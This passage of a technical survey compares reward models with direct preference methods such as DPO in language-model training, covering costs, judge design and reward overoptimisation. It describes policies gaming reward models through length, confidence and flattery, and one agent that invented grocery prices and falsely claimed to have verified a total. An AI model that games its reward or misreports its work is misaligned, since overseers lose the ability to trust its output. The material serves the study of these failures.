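Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, from 2022, trained a preference model partly on an AI's comparisons of responses, and used that model as the reward. The company's more recent statements are vaguer. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. It also said that it trains Claude with several kinds of reinforcement learning. The rankings could be used to train a scalar or generative reward model, or be used in a direct method, so Anthropic's current pipeline isn't evidence for or against any of these methods.

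*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* lists GPT-4 and Claude 3 as using reward-based methods, which matches older documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those documents do not establish how the companies trained their leading models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

### How far reward models remain the primary choice

The table compares 13 pipelines that developers described in enough detail to classify. "None described" means the developer's account doesn't mention such a stage.

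| Model | Year | Learned judge | Direct method | Reason given for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Scalar | Not yet invented | Human preferences are hard to write as a rule |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Two scalar models | None described | Separate models for helpfulness and safety, which can conflict |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Scalar, to select responses | DPO | DPO needed less compute and followed instructions better |
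| Tulu 3 | 2024 | Generative, to label pairs | DPO | DPO is simple and efficient |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | Scalar | DPO | DPO for what the reward model judges poorly |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Scalar, and generative with reference answers | None described | Different tasks need different rewards |
| *Kimi K2* | 2025 | Generative, the policy itself | None described | Checkable tasks improve the critic's other judgements |
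| OLMo 3 | 2025 | Generative, for chat | DPO | DPO prepares the model for reinforcement learning |
| *GLM-5* | 2026 | Scalar and generative | None described | Each type makes up for the others' weaknesses |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 2026 | Generative, against a fixed reference | None described | Some tasks have no verifiable answer |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 2026 | Generative, the policy itself | None described | Robust scores from few human labels |
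| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 2026 | Reward model of unstated type | None described | Each environment has its own scorer |
| *K2-Horizon* | 2026 | None described; verifiers | For the 3.7B and 7B models | Pairs to cure repetitive loops |

Twelve of the 13 pipelines use a learned judge somewhere, so developers clearly kept using learned judges after DPO arrived. Separate scalar reward models have become less common. Five of the six pipelines up to Qwen3 use one, but only one of the seven after it does, alongside rules and a generative model. In *DeepSeek-V4* and *Kimi K2*, the policy also acts as the judge. Checks and reference answers supply most of the reward in maths and code, which take up a large share of current training.

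The sample is too small and too dependent on who publishes to represent the whole industry, but these counts do show that developers don't simply choose between reward models and direct methods. Five of the 13 developers used a direct method, and four of those also used a learned judge, either to select or label responses for training or to score responses later in reinforcement learning.

Generalisation comes up three times in the developers' reasons. Meta mentioned it as a limitation for Llama 2, and collected fresh labels every week to deal with it. Moonshot hopes that a critic trained on checkable problems will judge other tasks better, and DeepSeek says that its policy's reasoning lets it generalise from a few human labels. Moonshot and DeepSeek are both arguing for generative judges, and DeepSeek is arguing specifically against scalar reward models, which the original claim was about.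 None of the 13 developers says that it kept a separate reward model because DPO generalises less well.

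## Costs and practical benefits of a separate reward model

Most of the reasons developers give for their choices concern engineering, specifically the resources a method needs to run and what else they can do with its parts. DPO originally appealed to developers because it kept fewer models in memory and generated no text during training. The memory saving has since shrunk a great deal, but the saving on generation has not.

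### Memory

Training a parameter takes far more memory than storing one. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing the memory that training needs, counts 16 bytes for each trained parameter in the usual set-up. The parameter takes 2 bytes, its gradient (the direction in which training should move it) takes 2, and the optimiser's running records take 12. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for the parameter. For a 70-billion-parameter policy, with all the other models the same size, the totals in gigabytes are:

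| Model in memory | PPO | GRPO with a reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, trained | 1,120 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Value function, trained | 1,120 | – | – |
| Reward model, frozen | 140 | 140 | – |
| Reference model, frozen | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Total | 2,520 | 1,400 | 1,260 |

These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores as it runs.

PPO uses 1,260 GB more memory than DPO. The value function accounts for 1,120 GB of this, which GRPO saves by not using one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, puts the memory saving at close to half of a run's total, roughly in line with the 44 per cent in this comparison. The reward model adds only 140 GB because it stays frozen while the policy learns.

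Even that difference disappears if developers drop the KL penalty from GRPO, because the objective then needs no reference model. Huawei Cloud did this when it trained *AgentOmnia* (2026), a model for tasks that involve tools. At 70 billion parameters, GRPO with a reward model but no reference model takes 1,260 GB, the same as standard DPO. DPO users can also save memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities before training and then removing that model from memory. Lambert says in his lecture that this cuts peak memory by about half, but by the arithmetic above it saves 140 GB out of 1,260, or 11 per cent.

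### Generation

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares how much computation the methods need. If running one token through a model counts as one unit, training on that token counts as about three. If all models are the same size, PPO takes about 10 units per token by the paper's formulas: 1 to generate it, 3 to run it through the reward, reference and value models, and 6 to train the policy and the value function. GRPO takes about 6 units. DPO takes about 4: 3 for training and 1 for the reference model.

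These counts understate the difference in time. Generation is only one of GRPO's six units, but it usually takes the longest because a language model writes one token at a time. A 1,000-token response needs about 1,000 consecutive passes through the network, whereas training processes all 1,000 tokens together.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70 per cent, 85 per cent and over 90 per cent of the time in each training step. Its own figures, for shorter responses, were 49 to 58 per cent. *Seer* (2025) found 63 to 87 per cent in three production workloads, and in one task a few very long responses nearly doubled generation time. Most of these measurements come from reasoning tasks, so the share is probably lower for ordinary chat.

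A scalar reward model adds little compute, because it reads a finished response in one pass and outputs one number. Training on fresh responses takes most of the compute, and a developer who uses online DPO has to generate them too. Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online runs suggest that responses a few steps old usually work about as well, which lets a developer generate and train at the same time.

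A learned scorer can reduce the compute needed for generation, because it can score a response before it reaches a final answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, took the value function from a PPO run on maths problems, froze it, and used its estimate of success as the only reward for further training of a 4-billion-parameter model. In one experiment they cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, which left about half of them unfinished. A verifier can't check a solution that has no answer. But when the frozen value function was given the first 4,096 tokens of two attempts at a problem, one that would succeed and one that would fail, it scored the successful one higher 84 per cent of the time. The resulting policy did better than one trained with a verifier under the same limit, and it used 19 per cent fewer GPU-hours. That saving excludes the compute needed to produce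 the scorer, which was trained on about 560,000 solutions marked by a verifier.

### Generative judges as a bottleneck

Scoring takes substantial compute when the judge writes out its reasoning, because it has to generate text. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, describe this scoring as a full inference workload that competes with the policy for processors. The judge may also be larger than the policy. In one of their tests, a 9-billion-parameter judge scored a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. *AgentOmnia* calls generative scoring a primary bottleneck. To reduce the delay, Huawei Cloud sends each response to the judge as soon as it is complete, and begins some checks while the policy is still writing.

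Idle hardware is a large part of the problem. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that training systems often reserve a fixed share of their GPUs, such as a quarter, for the judge, and that one 7B judge used less than 23 per cent of its GPU's capacity on average. Zhao and colleagues built a system that moves GPUs between generation, scoring and training as demand changes. It processed 1.5 to 2.05 times as many tokens in a given time as the two standard fixed arrangements. In one run, the policy took about 30 hours to reach a level that had taken more than 50. Better scheduling can recover much of the lost time, but generating the judgements still takes time.

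### One judge for several jobs

Despite these drawbacks, a separate reward model has several uses. The best-known is scoring responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. This helped in Li, Xu and Yu's simulations, but Ivison and colleagues found mixed results, so a developer needs to check the reward model on new prompts before relying on it.

The evidence is stronger for best-of-n sampling, where Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted results well. Developers can use the same selection step to filter training data, as Meta did for Llama 3.

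A reward model can also help developers decide which version of a policy to keep. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) used their reward model's scores to choose a stopping point, and report that these scores correlated well with the true reward. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, Lambert's early 2024 post on Interconnects, suggests testing the reward model itself with fixed comparisons, for example between two political viewpoints, to see which side it scores higher. A developer could repeat these comparisons after every update as a regression check, to test that the update has not broken something that used to work.

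A check that uses the same reward model the policy was trained on will share that model's errors. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers, the policy will learn to write them and the check will score them too highly. An independent check requires a different judge model or human raters.

A judge built for one project may also be of little use in the next. Zhao and colleagues note that generative reward models are typically specific to one training job, because developers write rubrics for a particular task and often revise them. Malik and colleagues found a similar problem when they used scalar reward models built from a different model than the policy.

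### Combining objectives

A developer who wants a policy to be both helpful and safe can score the two qualities separately and decide afterwards how to combine them. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while response B scores 0.5 for both. Averaging the scores with equal weights ranks A higher, by 0.55 to 0.50. Multiplying them, as OpenAI described for GPT-5, ranks B higher, by 0.25 to 0.18. A stricter option is a gate, which gives no reward to any response below a minimum safety score, however helpful it is.

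The weight can also adjust itself during training. Besta and colleagues cite Safe-RLHF, an extension of PPO with a separate cost model that scores harm. It uses a Lagrangian constraint, which in its basic form means maximising

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda\,(\text{average cost} - d)$$

where $d$ is the highest acceptable average cost. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the policy exceeds that limit and falls when it is comfortably below. The extra model takes more memory, at least 140 GB in the 70-billion-parameter example.

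With DPO, the developer has to decide the balance between objectives when labelling the pairs, and changing it later means relabelling them and training again. With separate scores, the developer can change a number in the reward formula, although the policy still needs more training to reflect the change. Each DPO pair also records only which response was preferred, not by how much, which was one of Lambert's objections to DPO in the Interconnects post. Offset DPO, a variant he covers in his lecture, partly fixes this by requiring a wider margin for pairs with a strong preference.

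### Correcting the judge during training

When a policy learns something undesirable, the developer can change the reward and continue training from the current policy. Huawei Cloud's *AgentOmnia* describes this kind of maintenance. In an audit of suspicious high-scoring outputs, the team found that the policy had invented prices for unlisted groceries in a shopping task and claimed to have verified the total. The team also compared successful attempts with failed ones and found that, on some tasks, up to 10 per cent of the policy's tool calls were malformed. Over 70 per cent of these malformed calls occurred in failed attempts, so the team had reason to reward correct formatting explicitly.

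Developers can edit a rule or a rubric directly, but they need new labels to correct a scalar reward model. Singhal and colleagues' method, D2PO, produces more training data from those labels. Annotators label a small batch of the current policy's responses, and the reward model trains on them. The updated reward model then labels many more pairs of the policy's responses, and the policy trains on those pairs with the DPO loss. The cycle repeats as the policy changes.

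Singhal and colleagues used a formula in place of annotators in four artificial tasks, so they could measure the reward model's accuracy exactly. When they kept the reward model fixed, its accuracy fell on most tasks as the policy's responses changed, sometimes to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. With regular relabelling, its accuracy stayed well above chance and sometimes improved.

Relabelling also reduced the number of new labels needed in a task that rewarded the use of certain common words. D2PO needed 100 new labels to reach the score that a policy trained only on the new labels reached with 300. A task with mathematical expressions showed no clear reduction. In a more realistic chat experiment, with 500 new labels from GPT-4, D2PO reached a higher reward than the alternatives, but the policies' results on AlpacaEval showed no consistent pattern. The largest model in these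 experiments had 7 billion parameters, so the size of the reduction may differ for current models.

Developers can train a policy directly on labels of its latest responses with DPO, without a reward model. A reward model lets them use those labels to score many more responses. This requires only modest generalisation, because the additional responses come from nearly the same policy as the labelled ones.

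### Building, tuning and testing

Training the reward model takes fairly little compute. According to Besta and colleagues' formulas, one pass through a set of preference pairs takes about 3 units of compute per token for a reward model and 4 for DPO, which also has to run the reference model.

Tuning the reinforcement learning that follows can take much more work. Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO made their policy worse at programming. In Singhal and colleagues' tests with 50,000 pairs and a fixed reward model, PPO did worse than standard DPO on two of the four artificial tasks. Applying the DPO loss to fresh responses did better than both on all four. Li and colleagues, who used a value function as the reward, had unstable PPO runs until they made only one update per batch of responses.

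The judge also needs testing, and ranking responses correctly is not enough. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the judge gives them 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The ranking is correct, but the second response should be above the group's average of 0.5, and the judge's score puts it below the average of 0.375. GRPO will therefore make a good response less likely. For *AgentOmnia*, Huawei Cloud tests candidate judges for this error, as well as for the order of their scores, the size of the resulting updates, consistency when they judge the same response again, and accuracy on difficult rubric items. A judge must reach a minimum on every test.

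A separate reward model also gives the policy one more thing to exploit. The value function that Li and colleagues used as a reward gave lower scores to longer solutions, even among equally correct solutions to the same problem. A policy trained on the raw scores stopped reasoning. They fixed this by correcting for length and converting each score to 0 or 1, so that the policy gained nothing from raising a score that was already high enough.

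### What a scalar model in particular offers

Most of the benefits come from having any learned judge. The three main types differ in how easily developers can use and correct them:

| | Scalar model | Generative judge | Separate DPO-trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores unlabelled prompts, selects responses, filters data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several objectives | Usually one model for each | One rubric can list them all | Usually one model for each |
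| Correcting an error | New labels | A new rubric or new labels | New labels |
| Work to score one response | One pass | One pass to read it, then one for each token written | One pass through each of two models |
| Graded score | Direct | May need conversion, which can lose information | Direct |

Singhal and colleagues compared different judges in D2PO and found that a separate DPO-trained model worked about as well as a scalar reward model. When they used the policy's own implicit reward as the judge, training failed on two of the four artificial tasks and went poorly on a third, but gave the best result on the fourth. They suspect that training the policy on its own noisy labels made it a worse judge. In their experiments, using a separate judge mattered more than using a scalar one.

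A scalar model has the advantage of producing a graded score in a single pass, which matters most when a developer scores dozens of responses per prompt or must run the judge on limited hardware. This advantage matters less if the scalar model judges the task badly, as on the long research reports where large generative judges were far more accurate.

### When DPO is still the sensible choice

DPO suits a team that has good preference pairs but cannot easily generate responses during training. The team can use much the same software and hardware as for supervised fine-tuning, and can compare datasets quickly. This helps because, in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the choice of preference data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO.

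In his lecture, Lambert says that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one. He thinks it works especially well in pipelines like OLMo 3's, where much of the training data comes from other language models. He also thinks most large developers have the engineers to run other methods with higher peak performance. He attributes DPO's slightly lower peak to the limited coverage of its fixed dataset, which is close to Song and colleagues' theoretical argument. This limitation would apply even if implicit and scalar rewards ranked unfamiliar responses equally well.

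DPO is also useful to large developers, for example to prepare a policy for reinforcement learning or to correct a narrow fault that is easy to show in pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

A small team can also get some of the benefit of a judge without building a reinforcement learning system, by using an existing reward model or a prompted language model to choose the pairs for offline DPO. Repeating the process with responses from the newly trained policy should recover more of online DPO's advantage, but each repeat requires another round of generation.

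## Experiments on reward hacking under optimisation

A reward model that makes few mistakes on held-out pairs can still produce a bad policy, because best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favour high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates. Stronger optimisation leads to overrated responses more often.

Suppose a reward model overrates one in every 1,000 of the starting policy's responses, scoring each a full point above all the others, and ranks everything else correctly. Only about 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain such a response, so a held-out test would hardly detect the fault. Best-of-10 sampling would pick an overrated response about 1 per cent of the time, but best-of-1,000 would do so 63 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning can produce overrated responses even more often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the penalised objective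 multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000 for each extra point of reward, so overrated responses would grow from 0.1 per cent of the policy's output to more than 95 per cent.

Response shift makes this worse, because the policy starts to write responses that the starting policy never wrote. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured the effect during PPO training. They also trained each reward model to predict the next token in its own preference data, and called a response "unsupported" if it contained a token that these predictions ruled out. On supported responses, the reward model picked the better of two 75.9 per cent of the time, about as often as on its held-out test set. On unsupported responses, it did so 58.1 per cent of the time. The share of unsupported responses rose during training,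 so held-out accuracy became a worse measure of how well the reward model judged what the policy was writing.

### The gold reward model

To plot how quality changes under optimisation, researchers need quality judgements at many points in many training runs, which are too expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its score and the gold score.

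The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that a simple curve describes the gold score if one measures distance from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning, the curves are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

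The coefficient $a$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The starting policy's gold score is defined as zero.

No training is needed to find $d$ for best-of-n sampling, because the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. To take an illustrative case, let $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$:

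| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Best of about | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at $d = a/2b = 2$. Sampling 22,000 responses to every prompt would do no better than sampling six, and with 24 million responses, the chosen one would be no better on average than a single random response.

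The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, it peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ and returns to zero at $d \approx 7.4$. In general, the gold score returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite, but Gao and colleagues found that the alternatives they tried predicted unseen data less well. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to $n = 60{,}000$.

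In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy had 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 sampling selected the right answer, a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. By $n = 30{,}000$, the gold score had recovered to 0.55 with an answer about potholes. The gold score fluctuates like this on a single prompt, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

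### Effects of model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ fitted every proxy, and only $b$ changed, falling as the proxy grew.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons did not fix this. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. One pass through 8,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.655 and led to much better gold scores.

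A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty, then varied the penalty in a separate test. A stronger penalty made the policy stop closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping: it can keep a policy from going past the peak gold score, but in this experiment it did not raise that peak. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

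KL divergence is also not a good way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error alone can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy would then have an expected gold score 1 point above average, because noise accounts for half the difference. The proxy score would overstate the improvement, but a higher proxy score would still mean a better response on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mostly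 to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the relationship between the two scores no longer holds.

This explanation suggests collecting new labels as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers covered the same total distance in $k$ equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each. If the coefficients stayed the same, the gold score would rise by

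$$b\,d \log k$$

For $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, four stages would add about 1.9 to a peak of 1.4. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the formula must fail for very short stages and they did not run the experiment. The direction of the effect agrees with Meta's weekly relabelling for Llama 2 and with Singhal and colleagues' relabelling experiments.

These experiments treat the gold model's labels as the truth, so they measure how far the proxy departs from those labels but not what happens when the labels themselves are wrong. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves might not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model, which their policies were not.

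### How much data buys how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They treat each response as having a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and ask how much a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$. They prove that

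$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise from one prompt to another.

The bound has two parts because the gain is limited both by how far the policy moves from its starting point and by how many of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. A policy that stays very close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best responses, even with full information about which they are, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues had observed. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and provide no information about the others. The best of $m$ draws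 from a normal distribution is typically no more than about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean, which gives the size of this limit.

With 3,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the second limit is about 4.2 standard deviations. Increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, to 300,000, raises it only to 5.2. If $p$ is 0.01, those 300,000 comparisons are no more useful than 3,000 that generalise perfectly. The theory also indicates that, with 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, increasing the KL divergence beyond about 13 gives no further gain.

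Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. As the theory predicts, the highest gold score reached by best-of-n sampling grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, plus a constant. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for growth in proportion to $M$. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, but fitted the two larger ones significantly worse. The pattern persisted after random noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

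These experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed policy and did not train a new one. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable also assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy too hard wastes effort but does not make the policy worse. Real reward models have systematic errors, so optimising against them too hard can lower the policy's gold score.

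### Overoptimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, while SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once the margin is large enough. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

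With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Policies with a small $\beta$, which allows more movement, often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter models declined soonest. IPO was the least affected and showed little or no decline with the largest model. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

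Developers usually monitor the DPO loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward, but among models of the same size, neither had a clear relationship with the win rate. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy could easily keep one that wrote worse summaries than an earlier checkpoint.

The mechanism in offline DPO differs from the one in RLHF. In RLHF, the policy writes an unfamiliar response, the reward model overrates it and the optimiser makes it more likely. Offline DPO never scores unfamiliar responses, and Xu, Fu and colleagues' counterexample showed that a policy can minimise the loss while mostly writing a response that nobody has judged.

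Rafailov and colleagues observed this drift in small networks that generated short sequences and learned from a single preference pair. All three direct methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

They also examined the fall in the probability of chosen responses, which Lambert's lecture describes as a side effect of DPO. Win rates improved as this probability fell, but got worse past a certain point, so a moderate fall is normal in successful training.

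In RLHF, a developer can correct the scores that led to reward hacking by labelling the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model on them. Offline DPO has no reward model scores to correct, so the developer has to either stop training early, using an outside judge to decide when, or collect new preference pairs, which turns offline DPO into iterative DPO.

### Length, style and flattery

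Many responses that reward models overrate share a feature that correlated with quality in the preference data. Length is the standard example. If longer answers in the data are usually more informative, a reward model can predict the labels well by rewarding length. The policy then learns to write answers longer than any the labellers saw, past the point where more words help. Gao and colleagues report policies giving very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

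DPO-trained models learn the same shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone explained more of the variation in the implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when a large $\beta$ kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on the simplest feature available.

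Adding a length penalty to the loss did not stop the policies from overoptimising, and may have made them overoptimise more. Length was evidently only one of the features the policies had learned to exploit.

In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert describes other examples of reward hacking, such as confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and repetitions of rare tokens that happen to receive high scores. Nobody prefers repeated tokens, so their high scores must be errors that the reward model made on unfamiliar text. But labellers may really prefer a confident tone, in which case the reward model has learned their preference correctly.

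Flattery can arise in the second way. If labellers tend to prefer answers that agree with their own opinions, an accurate reward model will give those answers higher scores. Collecting more labels from the same people would only strengthen this tendency. A study with a gold model cannot detect this kind of reward hacking, because the proxy and the gold model score it the same way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

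To find the shortcuts in a particular reward model, researchers used to have to guess them in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trained a language model to propose them. This explainer receives two responses that the reward model has scored and describes features that might explain the gap between the scores. The researchers test each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Suggestions that pass both tests become the chosen examples in a round of DPO training for the explainer.

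For three reward models, 38 to 48 per cent of the trained explainers' suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o without special training. More than half of the trained explainers' suggestions still failed at least one test, so a developer should check them before acting on them.

He and colleagues also used the explanations to correct reward models. They took human preference pairs, added a suspected shortcut to the rejected response without improving its substance, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen response. They report that this made the reward models more robust on benchmarks of reward hacking and largely preserved their general accuracy. The approach can remove an unintended preference for decoration, but it can't easily remove a preference for flattery if the labellers rewarded flattery, because someone first has to decide that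 the labellers were wrong.

### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is the usual defence against all of these errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when it can work in principle. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward model's score as the sum of the response's true value and an error, and show that whether the penalty works depends on how rare very large errors are.

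A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model except that a fraction $\alpha$ of the time it writes a response with an extreme score. If the reference model writes such a response with a much smaller probability $q$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\alpha \log \frac{\alpha}{q}$$

A policy can raise its average score by 10 points by producing a score of 100 one time in 10, a score of 1,000 one time in 100, and so on. The penalty depends on how $q$ shrinks as the score $t$ grows. The table compares a light tail, $q = e^{-t}$, with a heavy one, $q = t^{-3}$.

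| Extreme score | How often the policy produces it | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10.0 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.0003 |

With a light tail, 10 points of reward always require about 10 units of KL divergence, so the penalty works. With a heavy tail, the KL divergence required falls towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. No positive value of $\beta$ rules these policies out. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value has a light tail, they are no better than the reference model.

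If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true value grow without bound.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat looked approximately normally distributed, and so light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also ran an automated search for strings with extreme scores. A policy that used the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. They therefore found no way to get a huge score from these two reward models without a large KL divergence.

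The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training would lead to them. A developer can also rule them out by clipping the reward, since a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail. A second theoretical reason to clip is that Song and colleagues' guarantee for RLHF also requires bounded scores.

Ordinary overoptimisation can still occur when the error is light-tailed. The theorem for light-tailed error assumes that error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this probably fails in practice. For example, when a policy gains reward by making its answers longer, the error grows while the quality falls. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

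### Testing the remedies

An ensemble is the simplest addition to the KL penalty. The developer trains several reward models on the same data and trusts a response's score less if the models' scores differ. If four models give a response 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.65, but a cautious rule would use the lowest score, 0.1. A milder rule starts from the average and subtracts an amount that grows with the variance. Both rules protect against errors peculiar to one model, but they offer no protection if all four models have learned to reward length, because all four will then give long responses high scores.

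Dai and colleagues tested both rules with ensembles of four. Their proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, the gold model was based on Llama 3 8B, and the policy was Alpaca-7B. They report that the ensembles still overoptimised, as did most of the other methods they compared. Ensembles of large models also need a lot of memory. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, four frozen reward models would take 560 GB instead of 140 GB.

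Capping the proxy score did not work well either. The cap held the proxy score steady, but the gold score kept changing, so a proxy score that was safe at one stage of training was not necessarily safe later.

Dai and colleagues' method, behaviour-supported regularisation, acts on individual tokens. It modifies PPO's value function to assign the lowest possible value to any point in a response reached through an unsupported token, and leaves the values of other points unchanged. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, even towards responses that the reward model can judge well.

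With this method, the gold score kept rising for all three sizes of proxy and finished higher than with any alternative tested. Policies also moved further from the reference model without losing gold score than they could under a KL penalty. This supports the idea that unfamiliar responses cause much of the damage. The method still relies on the reward model for familiar responses, where the reward model disagreed with the gold model on about 24 per cent of pairs. It also helps little under prompt shift, because there may be no supported response to choose for a prompt unlike any in the preference data.

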